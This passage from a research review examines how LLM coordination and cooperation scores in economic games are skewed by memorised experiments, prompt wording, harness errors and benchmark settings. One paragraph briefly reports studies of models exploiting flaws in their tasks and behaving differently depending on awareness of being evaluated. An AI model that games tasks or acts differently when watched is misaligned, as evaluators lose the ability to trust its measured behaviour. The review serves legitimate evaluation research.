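| Named | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |
| Six new dilemmas, Circle and Square | 0–95% | 7–39% | 4–11% | 0–1% |

The three larger models cooperated reliably unless the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were removed. This need not come from memory of the prisoner's dilemma, since "Cooperate" sounds like the better choice even to someone who has never heard of the game. The smallest model's behavior is better evidence of recognition. It defected almost every time when the game was named, as textbooks recommend, but often cooperated when the same payoffs and action words appeared in a neutral task. Its results without the name varied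 widely between runs, so the 51% figure is rough.

These games test cooperation, but the same models also played named coordination games. When they answered without reasoning, all four came very close to an equilibrium in the stag hunt, and three did in the battle of the sexes. On 48 randomly generated games of all types, the best model came close to an equilibrium in 42% and the worst in none. Many of these games were harder than the named ones, and the percentages combine all types, so they don't show how much of the drop was due to the games being unfamiliar.

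Changing the payoffs so that the familiar move becomes a mistake is more informative than relabelling, because a model that recalls the familiar move will then choose differently from one that calculates the best move. Bin Tareaf did this for several games. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, players often defect in the last round, when their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, which removed any reason to defect at the end. Three of ten models still defected in the final round. One of them, Qwen3 32B, never defected in the first nine rounds but did so in 32% of final rounds.

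The ultimatum game gave a similar result. One player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects, and normally a rejection leaves both with nothing. People often reject offers below about a third. In Bin Tareaf's version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who cared only about points should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models set its threshold at 40, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, much as a person in the ordinary game might.

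When models are tested only on the standard version of a game, recall can look like progress. In another game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Larger Qwen3 models came steadily closer to the published distribution of human choices, with the distance falling from 0.64 at 4 billion parameters to 0.06 at 32 billion. The larger models may reason more like people or may remember the published results better, and we can't tell which from the standard game alone. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) suggests that memorisation may explain earlier reports of human-like play, partly because models failed at variants outside the known cases.

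The alteration most relevant to coordination is Bin Tareaf's change to the naming game. In the original version, all 24 copies saw ten names in the same order. Six of the models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point the scoring rule allowed. In the five for which Bin Tareaf kept the details, each of the first 20 interactions was a match on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the models were retrieving a known outcome rather than negotiating.

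Shuffling the list separately for each copy showed that this conclusion was wrong. The five models now needed 75 to 129 interactions, which means some negotiation was taking place. They still converged on the same name as before, so they also shared a preference for the name itself. A seventh model, Qwen2.5 7B, reached a convention in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. A habit of taking the first option partly explained what had looked like memory of an experiment. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this explanation doesn't apply to their result.

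Bin Tareaf also tried a version of the naming game that rewarded players for choosing different names, and reports that the finding of convention formation "is not reversed" in that version. Bin Tareaf treats this as a sign of robustness, but if the groups did keep converging, that would point to a fixed habit.

### When a model recognises the experiment

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations with language models, measured recognition on a large scale. In its September 2026 version, six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the instructions from published studies and tried to infer what each simulation was for. They succeeded in 65% of cases overall, with rates of 95% for bargaining games, 91% for public goods games and 63% for coordination games. Each model's coordination score is a multiple of 20%, so the coordination figure appears to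 rest on only five studies.

An earlier round with older models had given 51%, and the paper concludes that the problem grows as models become more capable. That trend is plausible, but the older models were shown studies from only 39 papers and the newer ones a much larger collection, so part of the difference may come from the studies. A model can also recognize an experiment it hasn't read about, since any careful reader can tell the purpose of a prompt that promises 100 points for choosing the same action as a partner.

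Recognition affects a score only if it changes behaviour. The audit repeated a simulation of social balance theory, which predicts, for instance, that a friend's enemy becomes an enemy. When the prompt listed who liked whom, some copies cited the theory in their reasoning, and 61% of the groups of three ended up in a balanced state. When the copies had to infer the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34%. The second version hid the theory but also made the facts harder to learn, so the drop can't be attributed to recognition alone.

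A model may also realise that it is being evaluated, whether or not it can name the experiment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for signs of this while testing whether models exploit flaws in their tasks. Models very rarely mentioned being evaluated, but the paper treats this rate as a lower bound on awareness, since a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing such awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some cases. Neither finding concerns economic games, and the effect of test awareness on coordination remains largely unknown.

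Having read about the games could raise or lower models' scores. Two copies of a model that both recognise a focal-point experiment may choose the textbook answer and match, even though they would have chosen differently in ordinary work. The word "game" can also lower scores. Flint Ashery and colleagues noted that their models often treated the partner as an opponent, and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the partner's points. That makes no sense in a game where both players always receive the same reward, and the models may have carried it over from the many games that are competitive. If newer models stopped making this mistake, their scores would rise even if they were no better at predicting a partner.

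A tester can reduce the problem by placing the choice inside an ordinary task. For example, two agents could each save a report without being told that anyone will compare the folder names. This would measure agreement in practice, but without a stated reward for matching, the test would be more like the "pick" condition than the "coordinate" one.

### What the remedies can do

Relabelling a game is the easiest remedy, but it disguises the game least. Barrie and Törnberg doubted that even strange symbols would stop a model from recognising a game, because the payoffs still reveal its structure. New labels also change which option stands out and what the actions seem to mean, so a lower score after relabelling does not prove contamination. Relabelling is most useful for testing whether a result depends on particular words. When Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced their letters with random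 six-character strings, groups still converged and still favoured one string over the other.

Some researchers choose labels among which the model has no favourite. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) used ten letters for a naming game on networks and checked 2,000 choices, which were spread almost evenly. In a game with many rounds, any agreement must then develop through play. In a single round without communication, the same precaution can remove everything the players could coordinate on, so that they match only by chance.

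Inventing new games goes further. Huang and colleagues built eight games with adjustable settings, so that a tester could use versions a model was unlikely to have seen. GPT-3.5 coped well with changes in temperature and prompt wording but poorly with changes in the games' settings. This could mean that it had memorised the standard versions or that it reasons poorly. Small games can't be entirely new. The 48 random games in the study of the prisoner's dilemma belonged to five structural types, and a model that knows the type has an advantage whatever the payoffs are. A game with an unfamiliar structure would be a stricter test, but researchers would first have to work out what counts as good play and how well people play it. Once they published the game, it would be new only to models trained before then.

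Private questions protect against memorised answers for longer. A tester can write many questions by one fixed recipe, publish some as examples and keep the rest private. If a new model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, and an older model didn't, contamination is the likely reason. But anyone who tests a hosted model has to send the private questions to its provider and trust the provider not to train on them. Other researchers also can't check the questions while they remain secret. Keeping questions private doesn't stop a model from using general knowledge of how people and models play, which applies to any question of the same kind.

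Perplexity checks look for memorised text directly. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a passage. For a passage of *n* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, it is

exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a published test question has a much lower perplexity than new questions written in the same way, the model has probably seen it. Testers can use this check only if they can get the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in a prompt, which many providers don't offer. The check can also miss a finding that the model learnt from differently worded text, which is the more important kind of contamination for focal points.

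Barrie and Törnberg also suggested examining a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises the game. In the study of the prisoner's dilemma, however, when the researchers removed the game's name, Llama 3 8B went from cooperating 2% of the time to 100% at temperature 0, yet the internal signal they were tracking hardly changed. They had formatted the prompts for the internal readings differently from those for the games, which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a tester who relied on that signal would have missed the change in behaviour.

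The most direct check is to search a model's training data for a test's questions and for papers about it, which anyone can do if the data are open. A developer with enough computing power could also train a model twice, once with those papers and once without, and compare the match rates to measure the papers' effect on that model. But few of the strongest models have open training data, and the effect in a small model might not carry over to a large one. For most of the models in a trend, testers will have to rely on comparing results on published questions with results on private ones.

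## How much does the wording of a game change the result?

The wording of a question can change a score even when the question is private and memory plays no part. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies of the same model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. When the instructions came as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell by 76 percentage points, while DeepSeek V3.2's changed by about 1 point. For comparisons over time, this difference between models matters more than the sensitivity itself. A wording that happens to suit the newer model can create a false trend, and one that suits the older model can hide a real trend.

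### What counts as the same game

A payoff-preserving change alters the wording, labels, order or story of a game but leaves the players, actions and rewards as they were. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define this precisely. Let *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, *a*₂) be player *i*'s reward when the players choose *a*₁ and *a*₂. Suppose the new version renames these actions ℓ₁(*a*₁) and ℓ₂(*a*₂), and gives rewards *u*′ᵢ. The change preserves the payoffs if, for each player and every pair of actions,

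*u*′ᵢ(ℓ₁(*a*₁), ℓ₂(*a*₂)) = *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, *a*₂).

A change in wording leaves the game itself the same if translating the new names back into the old ones gives the original payoff table. Researchers have tried at least six kinds of change that are meant to pass this test.

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Format | A paragraph becomes a bulleted list |
| Labels and order | "Cooperate" becomes "B", or moves to second place |
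| Technical or narrative description | A payoff table becomes a story about two firms |
| Social setting | The players are friends instead of chief executives |
| Persona | The prompt describes the player's character |
| Display of past rounds | A table of earlier moves becomes a series of sentences |

Some of these changes can alter more than the wording; a persona, for example, may bring a goal with it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave their models no goal in a public goods game. On average, OpenAI's o1-mini contributed about 5 of its 20 tokens to the shared pot, and Llama 3.3 70B contributed almost 19. Telling both models to maximise their own points would leave the rules unchanged, but it could shrink that gap because the models would no longer be choosing their own goals.

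In a coordination game, a good player should sometimes respond to a change in wording even if it preserves the payoffs. A player who wants only points has no reason to care what the actions in a prisoner's dilemma are called. But in a pure matching game, two agents choosing among folders called "final", "x91" and "k27" should match more often than two agents choosing among three random strings. A lower score with the random strings would not mean the model had become worse at coordinating.

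### One persona in three formats

In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, each player earned 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The persona described a strategic player who maximises its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour and adjusts its strategy. It was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table with labels such as "Goal" and "Strategy". Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times at a temperature of 0.3.

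A fuller analysis in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reported that GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list, a gap of 75.2 points (95% confidence interval 62 to 88). The study also varied the description of the game and the display of past rounds. The table shows how each change affected cooperation between copies, in percentage points.

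| Model | Persona: paragraph to list | Persona: paragraph to table | Description of the game: largest gap | Display of past rounds: largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Neither of Gemini's gaps in the last two columns is statistically significant, and GPT-5.2's is the only significant one in the last column.

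The three personas are worded slightly differently. The list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, whereas the paragraph mentions staying competitive only at the end of a sentence, so the list might sound more aggressive. But the table contains the same instruction as the list, and GPT-5.2 still cooperated about 97% of the time when given the table, so the format or the added labels must have mattered for that model. Gemini cooperated equally little when given the list or the table, so their shared wording may explain its drop.

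The descriptions of the game also differ in more than tone. One presented the choice as cooperating "fairly" or exploiting the other person, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 percentage points more often with it than with the standard description. Another described cooperation as "safer", although only defecting guarantees at least 1 point. Only the standard description mentioned the prisoner's dilemma by name, so some of the gap could come from models recognising the game.

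The effect of a format also depended on the partner. Ye and colleagues had each model play four scripted opponents as well as its own copy. Changing the paragraph to a list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the scripts and 75 points against a copy. Changing it to a table moved cooperation by an average of 59 points against the scripts and 1 point against a copy. Ye and colleagues attribute these differences to interaction between the agents, which is plausible, since one defection can provoke another. But the prompts also described the partners differently. In self-play, each copy read that the other player was a model with the same prompt framing, which could itself be a reason to cooperate. Whatever the cause, a test of wording against scripts doesn't show how much the wording will matter in self-play.

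Estimates of sensitivity can be unstable. Both papers also simulated a social network of 100 agents. In May, Ye and colleagues found that showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened the clustering of like-minded agents, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, they found the reverse.

### What a fall in cooperation does to matching

These experiments measure cooperation, but the published averages also reveal how often the two copies chose the same action. Let *c* be the share of choices that were cooperative and *d* the share of rounds in which the copies chose differently. Players average 3 points when both cooperate, 2.5 when one does and 1 when neither does, so the average payoff is

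1 + 2*c* + *d*/2.

When GPT-5.2's persona changed from a paragraph to a list, *c* fell by 0.752, which on its own would have lowered the average payoff by 1.503. The payoff actually fell by 1.478, so *d* must have risen by 0.05. The same calculation for all four models gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Model | Cooperation | Match rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −13.3 |
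| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | +12.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −2.7 |

Changing the format made GPT-5.2, which had cooperated reliably, defect frequently. This barely affected how often its copies matched, because both received the same new wording and mostly changed together. Gemini's copies matched more often, even though they cooperated less.

The same can happen in a single round. If the share of copies that choose A falls from 90% to 10%, the match rate is 82% both before and after. If the share rises from 50% to 90%, the match rate rises from 50% to 82%. The size of a framing effect on cooperation therefore doesn't determine the size of its effect on matching.

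### Stories about the players

*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used generated stories instead of a handful of fixed prompts. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 short stories for each of 60 combinations of topic, relationship between the players, and real or imaginary setting. Each story was supposed to describe a one-round prisoner's dilemma without showing the payoff table. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then chose whether to cooperate or defect in each story.

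Llama cooperated in 26% of the stories about sport and 75% of those about global politics in the 21st century. GPT-4o cooperated in 50% and 70%, so the topic determined which model looked more cooperative. GPT-4o also cooperated more often with allies (72%) than with neutral parties (61%) or enemies (44%). Some of the largest effects were not visible in the averages. Overall, GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time in both real and imaginary settings, but in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, its rate fell from 98% in real settings to 37% in imaginary ones.

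Some of this variation may come from differences between the games. In the example Robinson and Burden print, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank must each choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. If both choose strict conditions, they achieve moderate success. If the World Bank alone chooses flexible ones, its reputation gets a short-term boost. Nothing in the story indicates that the boost is worth more than the shared success, so a model that cooperates there may be choosing what is best for itself.

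Robinson and Burden also showed every story twice, swapping which option was A and which was B. The swap changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. Repeating an identical prompt can also change a decision, because sampling is random. But cooperation usually fell when it was the second option, and random variation wouldn't produce that pattern.

Most of the evidence on wording concerns cooperation, but *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) includes two coordination games, the stag hunt and snowdrift. In snowdrift, each player does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played these and two other games in six framings (neutral, business, environmental, social, team and international relations). For each combination of model, game and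 framing, 100 pairs of copies played ten rounds without communicating, and another 100 pairs exchanged a short, non-binding message before each move. The study mainly measured how often players switched actions between rounds, which doesn't show how often the copies matched.

Framing sometimes reversed the effect of the messages. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and increased it in five, all with a social or team framing. In the stag hunt, for instance, messages made Gemma 2 9B switch less often in the neutral and business framings but more often in the social and team ones. A researcher who tried only one framing could have concluded either that messages reduce switching or that they increase it.

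However, no framing prevented one coordination failure in the same study. In snowdrift without messages, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions every round in 583 of 600 pairs, and therefore in at least 83 of the 100 pairs in each framing. In 514 of those 583 pairs, the two copies' choices matched in every round, although either copy would have gained by choosing differently. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may have been avoiding whichever action they had just taken, and note that testing this would require showing past rounds in a different way. The switching could therefore depend on how past rounds are displayed, even though it persisted across all six framings.

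### How an old and a new model can change places

Lorè and Heydari gave an early demonstration of framing effects in 2024, when they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four games in five social settings. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reanalysed two of the settings, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends. They did not run any models. They read the cooperation rates off the published charts and converted them to counts out of 300, so the figures are approximate. For the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were:

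| Setting | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business meeting | 8.7% | 0% | −9 points |
| Friends | 32.3% | 98.7% | +66 points |

A tester who used the business setting would report that cooperation had declined slightly from one generation to the next, while a tester who used the friends setting would report an enormous rise. Each tester could have used the same prompt, temperature and harness for both models. Keeping the prompt fixed makes the comparison fair for that prompt, but the result may not hold for any other.

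Statisticians call this an interaction between model and prompt. Its size is the difference between the two changes, here 66.3 − (−8.7), or 75 points. If the friendly setting had raised both models' rates by the same amount, the interaction would have been zero and both prompts would have shown the same trend. The wording of a prompt distorts a trend only to the extent that its effect differs between the models.

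Averaging over prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because the answer depends on the mix. If a share *w* of the prompts uses the friendly setting and the rest use the business one, the average change is

66.3*w* − 8.7(1 − *w*).

This is positive when *w* is above about 12% and negative below that. A test's designer can therefore change the direction of the trend by choosing which prompts to include, so that choice needs its own justification.

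The stag hunt shows what can happen to a coordination score. GPT-3.5 chose the stag in 17% of business prompts and 34% of friendly ones, against 82% and nearly 100% for GPT-4. From these rates, it is possible to calculate how often two independent copies would match:

| Setting | GPT-3.5 match rate | GPT-4 match rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business meeting | 72% | 70% |
| Friends | 55% | 99% |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the rate of matching doesn't improve in the business setting but rises by 44 percentage points in the friendly one. The apparent lack of progress in the business setting also depends on the scoring rule. When GPT-3.5's copies match there, they mostly both choose the hare, worth 3 points each, whereas GPT-4's mostly share a stag, worth 10 each. Measured by average points, GPT-4 does much better, with 7.8 against 3.3.

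In snowdrift, much as in the prisoner's dilemma, the setting changes which model cooperates more. GPT-4 cooperates less than GPT-3.5 in the business setting (0% against 13%) and more among friends (99% against 34%). But GPT-4 is worse at anti-coordination in both settings, as measured by how often independent copies of a model would choose different actions. Copies of GPT-4 would do so at most 2% of the time in either setting, compared with 23% (business) and 45% (friends) for GPT-3.5.

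### Are newer models less sensitive?

If newer models reacted less to wording, the problem might fade with time. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a robustness score that could be used to track this. For two wordings, it is

*R* = 1 − *D* / log 2,

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. *R* is 1 if a model chooses each action equally often under both wordings, and 0 if it always chooses one action under the first wording and never under the second. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates above give GPT-3.5 a score of 0.93 and GPT-4 a score of 0.05. The paper's averages over all four games are 0.967 and 0.651, but it had deliberately shrunk the differences by 30% as a cautious check. Without that adjustment, they would be about 0.95 and 0.50.

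By this measure, the newer model was far more sensitive. However, GPT-3.5's high score is not evidence of skill. The model was insensitive partly because it hardly responded to the payoffs. In the business setting, it cooperated only 9% to 19% of the time in all four games, even though cooperating is always the better choice in one of them. Robinson and Burden describe Lorè and Heydari's results in nearly the opposite way, with GPT-3.5 highly sensitive to context and GPT-4 guided mainly by the structure of the game. Both descriptions have some basis in the data. In the business setting, GPT-4's cooperation ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the game, but among friends it was at least 98.7% in every game.

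Newer models are not clearly less sensitive to wording. Changing the persona's format shifted the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by more than 75 points, while those for DeepSeek V3.2 changed little. These results can't be compared directly with those for GPT-4, because the wording was changed in different ways. Determining whether sensitivity has declined would require testing successive models from the same developer on the same set of rewordings.

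It is unclear whether sensitivity to wording should fall as models improve. If the only goal is to score points, a better reasoner should be less influenced by the story in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but in a matching game it should pay more attention to any wording that a partner would also notice. A model could get a perfect robustness score across stories by always choosing the first option, as long as the order of the options stayed the same.

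### Errors in reading the answers

Some apparent sensitivity to wording may come from the harness rather than the model. Changing the prompt can change how a model phrases its answer but not what it chooses, and a crude scoring rule may then record a different choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Ye and colleagues, the harness recorded "defect" whenever it could not read a reply after one retry. Suppose a model always means to cooperate, but one wording makes 10% of its replies unreadable. Its recorded cooperation falls to 90%, and its partner sees defections and may retaliate. In a matching game, the effect depends on which action the harness substitutes. If it records B for every unreadable reply, two copies that always mean to choose A will match only 82% of the time at the same 10% rate. If most of both copies' replies are unreadable, the match rate rises again because the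 harness often records B for both.

Open-ended questions have a similar problem. If half of a model's replies are "New York" and the other half are "NYC", a harness that compares exact text will score a 50% match rate, although every copy named the same city. Asking for the city's full name could raise the score to 100%. The model would look highly sensitive to the prompt when only the way it wrote the city's name had changed. A newer model that followed formatting instructions more reliably would also appear to coordinate better.

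Reading errors probably don't explain the largest effects. Ye and colleagues asked for the same answer format with all three personas, so unreadable replies are unlikely to account for a 75-point gap between two of them. Lorè and colleagues found errors in only 39 of their 19,200 pairs, and including those pairs did not change which of their 96 comparisons were significant. Reading errors are a more serious possibility for gaps of a few points, like many of those found when the game's description or the display of past rounds changed. A tester can check by saving every raw reply, counting the unreadable ones separately for each model and prompt, and having a person or a second program rescore a sample.

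## Why do studies of coordination reach numbers that cannot be compared?

Two testers could give a model the same game in the same words and still get different scores if, for example, only one of them lets the players exchange messages before acting or cuts off their reasoning after 1,000 tokens. Coordination studies differ on about a dozen such settings, usually several at once, so a gap between two published numbers rarely has a single explanation.

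Sinishaw and colleagues use one-round payoff tables, which are about as simple as these tests get. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) has agents compete for forks around a dinner table. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gives each of two agents half of a maze map. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a survival game called Alem. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) asks players to pick numbers that add up to a hidden target. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses several games, including one in which two players try to say the same word.

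| Study | Task | Length | Messages | Past shown | Runs per condition | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinishaw and colleagues | Choose from a payoff table | 1 round | None | None | About 53,000 games in all | Joint payoff relative to an equilibrium |
| Hasan and BusiReddyGari | Share forks, 5 or 10 players | Up to 30 steps | 0, 1, 3 or 5 rounds before each step | Usually none | 20–30 | Share of runs that deadlock |
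| Davidson and colleagues | Solve a maze in pairs | Up to 50 turns | Free conversation | Whole conversation | At least 50 | Progress towards the goal |
| Tessera and colleagues | Survive and build as a team | One long episode | Broadcast to the team | Last eight steps and own notes | 10–20 | Share of available reward |
| Maini and colleagues | Reach a sum, 2–17 players | Up to 15 rounds | None | All earlier rounds and games | 18 groups, ten games each | Rounds needed |
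| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Say the same word | Up to 20 rounds | None beyond the words | Earlier words | 10–18 | Points, with more for an early match |

### Settings that push a score up or down

Most of these settings have a likely direction of effect, though not always a large one.

- Extra rounds usually raise the chance of a match. Players can adjust to each other, and they also get more attempts. Two players who match by luck in 10% of rounds will match at least once in 20 rounds 88% of the time.
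- A record of past rounds should help players settle into roles, but the measured effects are small. Maini and colleagues kept every earlier round and game in the prompt. Human groups got faster from game to game, while most groups of models barely improved.
- A known last round tends to lower cooperation, but it should matter less in pure matching, where nobody gains from a mismatch.
- The description of the partner can make a model more agreeable. Chat software normally presents incoming messages as a user's, and models trained to please users may give in too easily. Davidson and colleagues therefore labelled each message as coming from another agent.
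- A low temperature raises matching and lowers differing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun set it to 1, Hasan and BusiReddyGari used each provider's default, and Maini and colleagues chose a value for each model after trial runs. Defaults can differ between generations without any decision by the tester.
- A strict answer format lowers the scores of models that break it. A free format moves the problem to the software that reads the replies. In the maze study, the failures recorded for GPT-5 were reading errors. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which also confused the software and lowered their score.
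- A small number of runs has no direction of its own, but it makes large differences likely by chance. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 runs at the dinner table, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 47%.

More reasoning doesn't help every model. In small groups that learned how far their sum was from the target, Gemini 2.0 Flash needed 7.2 rounds on average and DeepSeek-V3 needed 8.5. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini needed 9.0 and DeepSeek 5.4, which reversed the ranking. The first gap is small compared with the variation between groups, but the second is not. Maini and colleagues also chose the temperature separately for each prompt, so reasoning may not account for the whole change.

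Messages usually help, but their form limits what they can achieve. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a case in which two agents must agree on yes or no. Suppose the first agent's evidence makes yes 70% likely, and the second agent's evidence lowers this to 55%, so the answer is still yes. The first agent has another clue that would lower it to 45%, but it can interpret that clue only if it knows what the second agent saw. It can work this out if the second agent sends "55%", and the two settle on no. If the second agent sends only "yes", the first agent can't work it out, and they stay with yes. With these numbers, agents that can send only answers reach the wrong decision in a quarter of cases, however well they reason. Language models gained less from sending probabilities in the maze task. The probabilities they stated were often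 no more useful than a proposed move until Shi and colleagues corrected the biases in those probabilities.

### One model that deadlocks in 90% of runs or in none

In the dining philosophers problem, a standard example from computer science, five agents sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both forks beside it to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at the same moment, each waits forever for the other fork, which is called deadlock. Identical copies that act simultaneously are prone to deadlock because they must act differently to avoid it, as in an anti-coordination game.

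Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested five language models and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked most often. They then changed its settings, mostly one at a time.

| Setting | Runs that deadlocked |
| --- | --- |
| Default: five players, simultaneous moves, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Last five steps shown | 90% |
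| Prompt without a stated goal | 100% |
| Prompt to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% |
| Prompt with a rule for which fork to take first | 0% |
| Ten players instead of five | 10% |
| Players move one at a time | 0% |

A study that allowed three rounds of messages and one that allowed none would lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. With 20 runs, the true rate after three rounds could be as high as 16%, still far below 90%.

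The number of messages may not be the only reason for the drop. In the three-round and five-round conditions, each agent received a separate prompt to state its plan before anyone moved. The one-round condition had no such prompt, and agents seem to have written their message in the same reply as their move. If so, their neighbours could read it only after everyone had acted, although the paper describes the message as coming first. The prompt to predict the neighbours' moves also included advice to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab a fork, which is part of the solution.

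Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a model coordinates. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because the model also mattered. Under the default settings, deadlock ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini. They also tested most of the protocol changes only on Gemini, which had the most room to improve. When players moved one at a time, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 55% to 60%. Claude's agents often waited until time ran out, which the study also counts as deadlock.

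The choice of score changes the ranking again. Players that moved at random deadlocked in 13% of runs, less often than any of the models. But as a group they ate 0.30 meals per step, compared with 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.5, which deadlocked four times as often. The study's fairness score can be even more misleading on its own. When the prompt stated no goal, Gemini's agents never ate, but they earned a perfect fairness score because they all ate the same number of meals.

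### Coordination or skill at the task?

A pair of agents can fail at a maze because they coordinate badly or because neither of them can solve mazes. Davidson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by testing 32 models in three conditions. In the first, a single agent saw the whole maze. In the second, a single agent saw two half-maps that together covered the maze, which tested whether the model could combine them. In the third, two copies of the model saw one half-map each and had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, a loss that Davidson and colleagues call the collaboration gap.

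The comparison doesn't fully isolate coordination. A single agent wrote out a whole route and could then review it, whereas a pair moved one cell at a time in a conversation of up to 50 turns. A model that loses track of its position in a long conversation would show a gap even with a perfect partner. Davidson and colleagues consider the limits on turns and context an unlikely explanation, but a single agent that also had to move one cell at a time would be a better control. The gap is also a poor measure of progress by itself, because it can shrink when a model gets worse at solving mazes alone.

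The score also depended on which model spoke first. GPT-4.1-mini and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. The stronger model tended to begin by defining a coordinate system, but when it went second it partly copied its partner's looser style.

The maze score gives partial credit. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the agents stop *b* steps from the goal, they score

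(*a* − *b*) / *a*.

With partial credit, a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, while an all-or-nothing score would give it zero. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39 with partial credit but solved only 1% of mazes, while copies of GPT-4.1 averaged 0.55 and solved 23%. The larger model looks moderately better with partial credit, but looks like the only one of the two that can do the task when only solved mazes count. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tied with GPT-4.1 at 23% of mazes solved but trailed it with partial credit, averaging 0.48.

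Tessera and colleagues separate the two abilities within a single game. Agents in Alem explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some rewards need only one agent, while others require several agents to act at the same moment, or one to finish a job that another has started. The benchmark reports each kind as a percentage of its own maximum. These are the results for teams of copies at the hardest setting:

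| Model | Individual rewards | Coordination rewards | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |

GPT-5.4 has the second-highest total, but Gemma 4 26B earned more than twice as much of the coordination reward as GPT-5.4 did. Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across a row, because the two kinds of reward have different maximums. The coordination column still depends on skill at the task, because agents have to collect materials and make the right tools before they can build something together. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only language model to earn more than 2% of the construction rewards, and many of the others may never have got far enough to try.

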